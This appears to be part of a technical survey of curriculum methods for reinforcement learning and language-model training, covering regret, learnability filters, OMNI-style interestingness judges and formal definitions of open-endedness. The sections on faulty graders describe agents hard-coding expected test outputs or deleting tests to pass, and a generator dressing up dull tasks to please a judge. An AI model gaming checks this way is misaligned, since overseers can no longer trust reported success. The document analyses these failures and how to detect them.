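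These estimates measure different things. Take a one-step task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, and an agent that succeeds with probability p and correctly predicts an average return of p. The average size of the prediction gap is 2p(1 − p). If worse-than-predicted results count as zero, the average is p(1 − p). The highest return minus the prediction is 1 − p, which is the true regret if perfect success is possible. So even with correct predictions, the first two estimates are highest for tasks that the agent completes about half the time, while true regret is highest for tasks it almost never completes.

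The estimates can go wrong in other ways when the predictions are poor. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both estimates from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* on 2,500 simulated navigation courses, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. The estimate based on the highest return correlated slightly with the success rate but not with p(1 − p). The estimate based on better-than-predicted results correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it was so noisy that it also favoured courses the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't predict its return well.

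Estimated regret can also be too high when chance affects the result. Suppose an agent must guess a coin flip before the coin is tossed. No agent can win more than half the time, so an agent that wins half the time has a true regret of zero. But its best return is 1 and its average is 0.5, so PAIRED's formula gives an estimated regret of 0.5, which training cannot reduce. Kanitscheider and colleagues warn that regret can therefore favour very random tasks.

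Better estimates solve this problem only if the randomness comes after the agent acts. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. The agent gets 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. It can't do better than guess, which gives an average of 0, but the best policy for each separate maze gets 1, so the true regret stays at 1 in both. Ordinary mazes in this example have a regret of at most 0.9, so a program that always picks the highest regret will keep choosing the T-mazes and neglect mazes from which the agent could still learn. Beukman and colleagues propose holding the agent's behaviour fixed on the mazes with the highest regret, then minimising regret on the rest.

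### Outcome variance

Rutherford and colleagues define learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p = 0.5. They explain it as the chance of getting a useful success, p, multiplied by the remaining room for improvement, 1 − p.

Sampling For Learnability tests the agent on thousands of random environments and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). The agent then trains on a mix of these and new random environments, and the method regularly repeats the selection. Across four kinds of navigation and puzzle environments, it outperformed methods based on estimated regret. Its advantage was clearest in the environments each agent found hardest. For a single navigating robot, the methods did about equally well on average over all random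 courses.

Rutherford and colleagues also tried 1 − p, after first removing every impossible course. This is close to true regret, and it worked about as well as p(1 − p). Without that filter it did badly, because it gave impossible courses the highest score. So regret works here, but it requires knowing which courses are possible. Multiplying by p avoids this requirement, but it also gives a score of zero to possible courses that the agent can't yet complete.

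Chance is a problem for outcome variance too. Guessing a coin flip always scores 0.25, the maximum, and jungle planks would stay at 0.16. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to environments with deterministic rules and pass-or-fail results.

### How the measures rank the same tasks

The table below scores six invented tasks. "Slow" is the slow average of the success rate, "now" is the fast average, and "best" is the highest success rate any agent could achieve. The band includes tasks with a current success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. Estimated regret is the agent's own best result minus its average.

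| Task | Slow, now, best | In band? | Learning progress | True regret | Estimated regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tests | 0, 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bug out of reach | 0, 0, 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard bug | 0.05, 0.1, 1 | No | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Coin guess | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Routine bug | 0.8, 0.9, 1 | No | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
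| Mastered bug | 1, 1, 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the coin guess falls within the band, and there is nothing to learn from it. Widening the band to 0.05 to 0.95 would add the hard bug and the routine bug without excluding the coin guess. The coin guess also has the highest outcome variance, and the hard bug and the routine bug have the same variance as each other.

The hard bug scores highest on learning progress, and the coin guess scores zero. Without the reweighting function f, the routine bug would rank above the hard bug, because its success rate rose by 0.1 while the hard bug's rose by only 0.05.

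True regret is highest for the bug that is out of reach. An expert could fix it, so the agent has a lot of room to improve, but an agent that never succeeds may get no useful signal from it. Yuan and colleagues similarly criticize regret because it reflects what could be learned in theory, and so often selects environments beyond the agent's current ability.

### Filters in language-model training

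Group-based training algorithms such as GRPO give developers of language models a practical reason to care about p(1 − p). If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group's average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. (Some versions also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and this penalty still applies.)

If each of eight attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

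| Success rate p | p(1 − p) | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The chance that a group of two attempts is mixed, with one success and one failure, is 2p(1 − p), twice the outcome variance. Larger groups require less careful task selection. With eight attempts, a task with p = 0.1 produces a mixed group more than half as often as a task with p = 0.5.

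*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a simple filter called dynamic sampling. It makes 16 attempts at each question, discards questions where all the attempts pass or all fail, and draws new questions until the batch is full. Without the filter, more of each batch is wasted as training continues, because the share of questions that the model always answers correctly grows. The filter raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of five changes to the training method. The developers added the filter last, so we don't know if it would help as much without the other four changes.

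*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such benefit. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling used more training resources but didn't improve accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a question's correct answers and leave only the worse ones. This explanation doesn't fit DAPO as its developers describe it, because its filter removes whole questions.

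Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, go further and favour questions near p = 0.5. At each training step, their method tries a pool of questions about four times larger than it needs, usually with eight attempts each, and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p). They tested it on small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three training algorithms. (VinePPO is a version of PPO that makes extra attempts to estimate how well a partial answer is going.)

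| Algorithm | Training questions | Accuracy without and with LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Competition mathematics | 19.1%, 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | School mathematics | 51.1%, 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | Competition mathematics | 22.8%, 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | School mathematics | 53.2%, 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | Mixed mathematics | 35.5%, 37.1% | 1.5 times |

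The last column shows how many times fewer steps the model needed to reach the best accuracy of ordinary training. The saving in time is smaller, because choosing questions takes extra attempts. A PPO step took 280 seconds with LILO and 220 without it, so 2.5 times fewer steps made training about twice as fast. Final accuracy improved modestly but consistently, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, for small training steps and under some simplifying assumptions, the expected improvement from one step is at most p(1 − p) multiplied by another factor. So a question with a low p(1 − p) can't improve the model much, but a high p(1 − p) doesn't guarantee improvement. For example, when they continued training a model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, plenty of questions still had a high p(1 − p), but training on them barely helped.

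The proof also applies less directly to GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This makes the average squared weight equal to 1 in every mixed group, so the weights in a group with one success in eight are as large overall as in a group with four. The success rate then matters mainly through its effect on the chance of getting a mixed group.

These filters can neglect the hardest questions. At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success, so DAPO usually discards the question even though the model still has almost everything to learn about it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism and adapts the number of attempts to each question. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard questions.

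Another approach is to generate new questions at the right level of difficulty. *Frontier Learning* (2026) generates puzzles, mathematics problems and graph problems during training. It estimates regret from attempts already made during GRPO training, and adjusts the generator's settings to produce more problems where regret is high. Across five kinds of task, this worked better than training on a fixed pool of problems or on random ones. The largest gains came in long training runs, where the other methods stopped improving. A fixed pool probably becomes less useful as the model masters more of it. On the DICE task, the method scored 71.8, against 33.3 for the alternatives.

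### One agent at one moment

All of these scores change as the agent learns, which causes problems both for auditing a finished curriculum and during training. When Foster and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics, it eventually answered almost 95% of the training questions correctly, and it became hard to find useful ones with their method. With VinePPO, they had to double the candidate pool. They also tried storing learnable questions and refreshing the store only occasionally, as Rutherford and colleagues do for navigation, but their language models badly overfit to the stored questions.

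A score can also be wrong when it is first measured. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 0.1, it will fail eight out of eight attempts about 43% of the time, which makes the task look impossible. Anyone reporting the learnability of a set of tasks should therefore state the model, its version and the number of attempts.

### When the grader is wrong

These measures are calculated from the reward, so they are only as reliable as the program that assigns it. Suppose an agent is asked to fix the discount bug in the online shop, but instead learns to hard-code the totals the tests expect. Its success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and learning progress, regret and p(1 − p) all change exactly as they would if it had learned to fix the bug.

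A faulty grader can make an impossible task look learnable. The task with contradictory tests has no legitimate solution, so every attempt fails and DAPO's filter discards it. But if one attempt in eight deletes one of the tests and the grader accepts the result, the group is mixed and the task passes the filter. Under GRPO, the successful attempt gets a weight of about +2.6, and training makes deleting tests more likely. As the trick becomes more common, learning progress rises, and a curriculum based on it will select the task more often. Methods that give extra weight to rare successes on hard tasks could make this worse, since those successes may come from similar tricks.

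Developers try to prevent this. Kanitscheider and colleagues realised that their agent could collect bonuses by repeatedly dropping an item and picking it up again, so they gave a bonus for another copy only if the agent then held more of that item than at any earlier point in the episode. *DAPO* checks final answers against known solutions because a learned grader is easier to exploit. It also rewrites mathematics questions to have whole-number answers, which are easier to check correctly. Software tasks are harder to protect because the agent may be able to change the files that the grader relies on.

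None of the experiments above tested what a learnability-based curriculum does when some of its graders are faulty. To tell real progress from exploitation, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the training reward, such as hidden tests that the agent can't read or change. If the success rate rises on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, the agent is probably learning to exploit the grader.

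## Interestingness: language models as judges of what is worth learning

A task can be new and learnable but still not worth learning. Suppose a generator keeps making copies of the discount bug with different numbers. An agent that has overfit to the original might start each copy with a success rate of 0.6 and climb to 0.9, so every copy would show learning progress. The copies would also differ under a novelty score that compares program text. The generator could make these copies forever, and the agent would learn little beyond this one bug.

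Zhang and colleagues built OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) to deal with such variants. Their example is an agent stuck rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. They doubt that a better formula would help, and argue that programs which maximise the many existing formulas for novelty, diversity and curiosity often score well without doing anything interesting. An agent rewarded for novelty, for instance, can produce endless trivial solutions that differ only superficially. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people or programs try to maximise it.

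People often recognise a dull variant at once but would struggle to define one. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people write about what interests or bores them. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a language model to make this judgement, and call it a model of interestingness.

### How OMNI uses a "boring" verdict

OMNI first gives each task a training weight based on the agent's learning progress. It then sorts the whole pool of tasks, and repeats the sorting each time it tests the agent:

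1. It takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and puts it in the interesting set.
2. It shows the language model the interesting set, described as tasks the agent does well, and asks which of the unsorted tasks are interesting.
3. It moves the tasks that the model labels boring into the boring set.
4. It repeats these steps until no unsorted tasks remain.

Finally, it multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

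Suppose the agent is best at collecting wood. "Collect wood" goes into the interesting set, and the model labels "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring. The agent's next best task among those still unsorted, perhaps "place table", then joins the interesting set. So a task counts as interesting here if it doesn't repeat something the agent already does better. "Collect wood" stays in the set after the agent masters it, but its learning progress falls to about zero, so the agent rarely trains on it.

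Multiplying a task's weight by 0.001 nearly removes it from training. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all had the same learning progress, the interesting ones would get 14% of the training without the verdicts and 99.4% with them. Wrongly judging a task boring therefore does more harm than wrongly judging it interesting, which only leaves the task with the weight based on its learning progress.

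The prompt depends on the environment. For Crafter, the two-dimensional version of Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-3 that a player wants to learn as many different skills as possible, listed the tasks the player does well, and asked whether each of the other tasks is interesting. They put three worked examples before this question. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting but making a stone sword as interesting.

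The experiments in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions, used GPT-4 and a longer prompt. The prompt describes the objects and actions, and it instructs GPT-4 to look for tasks that are novel, diverse and worth learning and to give reasons before its verdicts. The worked examples in the prompt label recombinations of known tasks as boring.

### What the agents learned

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues removed the game's survival elements and kept 15 tasks, which they defined as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible ones, for which they assigned the agent a success rate of zero. BabyAI had 1,364 tasks, one for every sequence of one to five instructions from a list of four. The third test, AI2-THOR, is a realistic simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks.

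The OMNI paper compares its method with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned once its success rate reaches 20% in the first two environments or 60% in the kitchen.

| Environment and tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
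| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, all tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, tasks tried by each method | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The agent trained with OMNI in Crafter also learned more tasks overall, even though it hardly trained on the boring ones. This may be because the tasks build on each other, so an agent practising an advanced task also practises the steps leading to it, often several times in one attempt. The gain could be smaller where tasks don't build on each other. OMNI also did best when the researchers put survival back into the game, though they ran that version only three times. In BabyAI the ranking was the same, but even the best agent learned very little of the full task set.

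Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model with an "oracle", a judge they designed by hand. In Crafter, the oracle gave full weight to their 15 interesting tasks and 0.001 to everything else. In BabyAI, it gave full weight only to single instructions. OMNI did nearly as well as the oracle in both environments, and only one of the differences they tested was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. The researchers decided in advance that numerical repeats of known tasks were boring, and the worked examples in the Crafter prompt label them that way, so GPT-3 could have matched the oracle by copying the pattern. The experiment shows that an agent learns faster when it skips such repeats and that a language model can apply this rule during training, but not that GPT-3 would have found the rule by itself.

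GPT-4 had more freedom in the kitchen experiment. The prompt described which tasks the agent could and couldn't do but gave no worked examples. GPT-4 then proposed three new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one case, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

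But the other two methods trained on random tasks, which could require up to ten conditions in a row. One task was to pick up and break an egg, put a potato in the sink and slice the bread. Most of these tasks were too hard for the agent. GPT-4 may have done better because it suggested easier tasks rather than more interesting ones. Each method was also scored only on tasks it had tried, so the three scores are based on different sets of tasks.

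### The same task can be dull for one agent and new to another

Zhang and colleagues tried two other kinds of boring task in Crafter, with shorter training runs. The first kind combined two interesting tasks, as in "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". With these added, OMNI still came out ahead, learning 11 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress and 3 for random choice.

They also used these compound tasks to test a simpler judge. It uses a sentence-embedding model to convert each task description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings are close together. It then groups similar descriptions and treats a task as boring if its group already contains an interesting one. This worked as well as GPT-3 when it only had to filter out numerical repeats, but significantly worse with compound tasks. "Collect wood and collect stone" is longer than either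 of its parts and can look more novel than "collect coal", even though an agent that can do both parts has little left to learn from it.

So a simple formula was enough for the easiest kind of variant, but the language model was better when the judgement depended on what the agent could already do. Zhang and colleagues tested no other formula for interestingness, and they rely on earlier research for their broader claim that such formulas fail.

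The second kind of task replaced words with synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled these boring, but the agent knew no English. It received each task as a set of unrelated word codes, so it had to learn what "gather" meant from scratch. The researchers' oracle therefore counted synonyms of the 15 tasks as interesting, for a total of 90 interesting tasks.

With the original prompt, the agent learned 307 tasks of all kinds, about the same as the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. Zhang and colleagues then added a note to the prompt saying that the agent didn't know any synonyms. GPT-3's outputs changed, and the agent learned 393 tasks, compared with 389 with the oracle. The agent learned 66 interesting tasks with either prompt, so the note helped mainly with the other tasks.

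A model of interestingness therefore needs information about the agent as well as the task. In this case the researchers knew what was wrong and could explain it in a sentence. In their early tests, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their judgments when given the agent's different success rates on synonymous tasks, without an explanation for the difference. Supplying such results may be more practical when nobody knows the agent's weaknesses in advance.

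### OMNI-EPIC: a model that also writes the environment

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI could only choose from an existing list, and in the kitchen GPT-4 could only combine the objects and actions already there. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed much of this restriction by having language models write the environments as Python programs. (EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code".) The system starts with an archive of three task descriptions and then repeats these steps:

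1. **Look up earlier tasks.** It picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones that agents failed to learn.
2. **Propose a task.** A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
3. **Write the environment.** A language model turns the description into code for the simulated world, the reward and the end of the episode, plus a separate function that checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
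4. **Check for interest.** A second model of interestingness compares the finished task with the most similar tasks in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the system discards it and proposes another.
5. **Train an agent.** The agent starts as a copy of the one that learned the most similar earlier task.
6. **Check for success.** If the agent has learned the task, the task joins the archive. Otherwise a language model revises the environment, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. After a fixed number of failed revisions, the task joins the archive as a failure.

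The first model receives only part of the archive, so it may repeat an old task. This is one reason for the second check. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to science, where a researcher has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. They also expect a model to be better at evaluating a task than at inventing one.

However, the search can miss repeats. Suppose the archive contains the online shop's discount bug and the new task is an invoicing program with the same mistake described in different words. If the search doesn't retrieve the old task, the second model can't detect the repetition.

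Faldor and colleagues ran the full loop five times with a simulated R2D2 robot that could move forwards and backwards, turn and jump. In the run they illustrate, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected 1. New tasks built on earlier results. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

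Only one rejection in 23 tasks could mean that the proposals were good or that the second check was lenient. The system did produce some near-copies. In both tasks 18 and 19 of this run, the robot must push a two-metre-wide, five-kilogram cube into a target zone with a three-metre radius on a 50-by-50-metre floor. The tasks differ mainly in where the robot starts and whether the episode ends when the cube reaches the zone.

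In a longer run, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that agents could learn every task, which let them generate 200 tasks. These range from kicking balls to delivering objects and crossing difficult terrain. One cluster of tasks involves fetching objects, with variations in the setting, the time limit and the number of objects. The researchers suggest that such variations could make agents more robust. In Crafter, however, changing the number of objects was what made a task boring. Both views can be reasonable, since fetching several objects may require planning that fetching one doesn't, but whether a task counts as interesting depends heavily on which differences someone treats as meaningful.

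Removing both the interest checks and the prompt's request for interesting tasks made the archive significantly less varied in repeated runs. This comparison doesn't measure how often the checks are right.

Faldor and colleagues did ask 50 people to check another part of the system, the function that decides whether an agent has completed a task. People agreed with it 72.7% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the tasks were interesting. But the function's mistakes can also affect later judgements of interest, because the system uses its record of successes and failures to decide what to propose next.

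One generated program shows how such mistakes can arise. The task is to clean up a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and wood one piece at a time and putting each into the right bin. The code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when it then touches the correct bin. The bins are solid boxes, so pushing a brick against the outside of the correct one would count as placing it. The success function uses a list of placed objects that the reward code fills in, so it has the same error. This is an exception to Faldor and colleagues' argument that the success function is harder to exploit than the reward because the agent doesn't train on it.

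### Inventing tasks for language-model agents

The same loop could generate software tasks by replacing the robot's world with a description, a working environment and a grader. Faldor and colleagues also suggest using it for mathematics problems and games. Language models already write many of the tasks that other language models train on, as in *Agent World Model* and in *SPADE*, where one model designs environments for another.

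The signals that guide these newer systems mostly measure properties other than interestingness. *Sage S2.1 Flash* makes tasks harder by chaining more tools together. *Frontier Learning* looks for problems with high regret, and *SPADE* measures how similar its environments are in meaning. A task that chains many tools can still be pointless, and a problem with high regret can be of the same kind as many earlier ones. A model of interestingness could add a useful check by comparing each proposal with what the agent already knows.

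Of the four candidate tasks from the beginning, the model should label the renumbered copy boring and the web-shopping task interesting once the agent can fix the discount bug. It might also label the unsolvable task interesting, because two contradictory tests can be hard to spot in a long program. In OMNI-EPIC, the problem would show up only when training failed, and the system might then "repair" the task by loosening its success check. So the model's judgment can't replace a check that the task has a legitimate solution.

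Renamed commands are harder to judge. A language model would probably label a shopping site boring if its only change was "find" instead of "search". That would be right for most agents, which, unlike the Crafter agent, understand both words. But AgentLM-7B did far worse after such a change, so the renamed site would be useful practice for it. As with the synonyms in Crafter, the model would need the agent's results to label the site correctly.

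### What happens when a generator tries to please the judge

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method. They warn that if developers train a task generator to produce whatever the model of interestingness approves, the model may eventually stop being a good guide to what is interesting. For example, the generator might learn to make the discount bug sound new by presenting it as "restoring trust in a failing marketplace" and giving the shop an elaborate history, without changing the work the agent has to do.

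OMNI puts little pressure of this kind on its judge. In Crafter, the model only sorts a fixed list of tasks. OMNI-EPIC discards rejected tasks and tries again, which favours tasks that happen to pass the check but doesn't train the generator to produce them. *SPADE* trains its designer, and if a system like that used judgments of interestingness as the reward, training would directly reward the designer for tasks that the judge wrongly rated as interesting.

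Even without such training, a fairly accurate judge can let through many dull tasks, because a generator can produce an endless supply of dull variants. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of dull tasks and accepts 90% of interesting ones. If half the proposals are dull, 10% of the accepted tasks will be dull, but if 95% of the proposals are dull, that share rises to about 68%.

Zhang and colleagues propose human feedback as the remedy. People would rate some of the model's judgments, and developers would train the model on these ratings, repeating the process whenever the model started to go wrong. This resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model of what people prefer and use it to train an agent. Zhang and colleagues say the feedback could also help steer the system away from dangerous tasks. They haven't tested the proposal, and it would work only if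 people agree enough about what is interesting to give consistent ratings.

### How well models match people's judgement

The best recent evidence on this comes from research proposals, which people also judge partly by whether they are worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals and includes only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

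People agreed only moderately. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, 68% for confident preferences afterwards, and 77% on the final 92 pairs. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. Quick individual ratings of training tasks may therefore be very noisy, and developers who collect them could add a similar discussion stage to reduce the noise.

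The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at general agentic work. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and with so few pairs it is hard to tell which models judge better.

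These results may understate what models can do. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how directly proposals answer the question when both answer the same one. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objected that people seemed to have only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

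Choosing between two serious proposals is also much harder than noticing that "collect 2 wood" repeats "collect wood", so a model could fail *TASTE* and still be good at rejecting near-copies. The results raise more concern about models' ability to judge whether a task is worth learning, which is the other half of the definition of interestingness.

Models do much better at research when someone else chooses the question. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and human experts the same eight AI research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed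 to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely the proposals matched papers published in 2026. As a human standard, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched each other. On average, the models' proposals reached 18% of that standard.

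A low match could mean that a model has found something people overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst ratings. A judge that rates tasks highly just because nobody has thought of them could therefore fill an archive with weak tasks.

Their results differ from Hall and Myers's in one respect. The models matched human papers more often on the problem and the reasons for studying it than on the method. But matching a problem that people work on is easier than picking a better one, so both findings can be true.

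Models also tend to produce a much narrower range of research ideas than human researchers do, according to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). Zhong and colleagues scored diversity by how rarely parts of a proposal, such as its problem or method, also appeared in similar proposals. In machine learning systems, human papers scored 85%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when it could choose any topic, and 53% when it received a topic and could look up earlier proposals. This gives some support to OMNI-EPIC's approach of showing the model part of the archive, though the model's ideas still overlapped far more than people's did.

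## Open-endedness as a formal property of a sequence

The scores described so far apply to one environment or task at a time, but open-endedness is a property of a whole process. Earlier tests for it, such as the one Geb passed, were built for evolving worlds. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) propose a definition for any process that produces things in sequence. Whether a process qualifies depends on how well an observer can predict what comes next.

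### Two conditions on an observer's predictions

In the definition, a system S produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An artifact can be anything, such as a game-playing program, a research paper or a training environment. An observer O uses the artifacts seen up to time t to build a statistical model that predicts later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the model built from the first t artifacts predicts artifact T. E[ℓ(t, T)] is the loss averaged over any randomness in the system.

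The system is novel to the observer if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

With the observer's model frozen at any time, every future artifact must eventually be followed by another that the model predicts even worse, though easily predicted artifacts can come in between.

The system is learnable to the observer if, for every T and every t < t′ < T,

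E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The more earlier artifacts the observer has seen, the better it must predict any given later one. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if both conditions, novelty and learnability, hold.

The invented losses below satisfy both novelty and learnability. They rise along each row because later artifacts are harder to predict from the same history. They fall down each column because a longer history makes the same artifact easier to predict.

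| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Learnability here concerns what an observer can predict, not what an agent can learn to do. Suppose a generator produces increasingly elaborate coding tasks, each with tests that contradict each other. An observer might get better at predicting the tasks, so the sequence could count as open-ended even though no agent could solve any of them.

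In Hughes and colleagues' definition, the loss determines which features interest the observer, so there is no separate condition for interestingness. In their example, a research student reading another lab's papers ignores the font but pays attention to a new method. They add that the loss must be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could throw away the real artifacts, invent its own, and declare the system open-ended.

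The novelty condition also sets no minimum size for the increases. If the frozen model's losses were 4, 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and so on, they would rise forever without reaching 5, and the system would pass even though later artifacts were hardly any more surprising than earlier ones.

### Compression and a probabilistic version

Hughes and colleagues also state the definition in terms of compression, and conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. They are related because good predictions allow short descriptions. An ideal code needs 3 bits to record an artifact that the observer gave a probability of 1/8, and 10 bits if the probability was 1/1,024.

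L(t, T) is the number of bits the observer needs to encode artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. Novelty requires that for every t and T > t there is a T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Learnability requires that L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. The code may be lossy, as long as the reconstructed artifact stays within a fixed error of the original, so the observer doesn't have to encode details such as colour.

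The learnability condition is very strict in either form. One artifact that tells the observer nothing about one later artifact is enough to break it, because the loss then stays level instead of falling. For a sequence of 1,000 artifacts, checking each added artifact against each later one takes about half a million comparisons, and all of them must come out right. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a more practical condition, that the loss should be unlikely to rise as the history grows:

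P[ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)] < δ

They leave open whether δ should be a constant or depend on t, t′ and T. A small constant would be hard to satisfy when t′ is one step after t, because one more artifact usually changes a prediction only slightly, and by chance may make it worse almost as often as better. Allowing a larger δ for short steps would avoid this.

They suggest loosening novelty similarly, so that the loss is unlikely to fall as T grows. But this is stricter in one respect than the original condition, which only requires a harder artifact somewhere later in the sequence. A sequence that alternates between easy and ever harder artifacts meets the original condition but could fail this one.

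### Televisions, aircraft and Go

An observer watching random noise on a television predicts it better at first, as it learns how often each brightness occurs. Once it knows the distribution, the remaining error is due to chance and is the same for every future frame. The noise is therefore learnable for a while but not novel. Classifying the noise as not novel is an advantage over measures that reward surprise alone, which can leave an agent stuck watching noise.

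Suppose somebody regularly switches the television to a new channel with a randomly chosen distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, but seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. Under a strict reading of the definition, novelty may fail too, because if the same random process picks every channel, a channel far in the future is on average no harder to predict than the next one.

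Hughes and colleagues use aircraft designs to show that open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse may find each new design novel but can't learn the principles behind it. A superintelligent alien understands all the designs and finds nothing new. The designs are open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds them both novel and learnable.

The paper's first real example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The artifacts are the successive versions of its policy during training. These versions play winning moves that professionals would rarely choose, and people who study the program's games improve their results against it. No version would be novel to an oracle that already knows perfect play and looks only at win rates. An average player would eventually stop learning from the program because its style becomes too strange to follow. Go also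 has a finite number of positions, so the program can't keep improving forever.

POET is another of their examples. Random changes to its obstacle courses supply novelty, and because each change is small, a course's ancestors are a good guide to what it looks like. They expect POET to run out of novelty once its agents can solve every course its encoding can describe.

Hughes and colleagues give an example of a system that is not open-ended: a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) whose training data is fixed. Since the model learned the distribution of that data, the distribution is learnable, and an observer who also learns it will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover a model that developers keep retraining on new data, or one that uses its context to combine ideas and check them against outside evidence. *Safety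 Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) accordingly places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with models that have a memory and agents that modify themselves in between.

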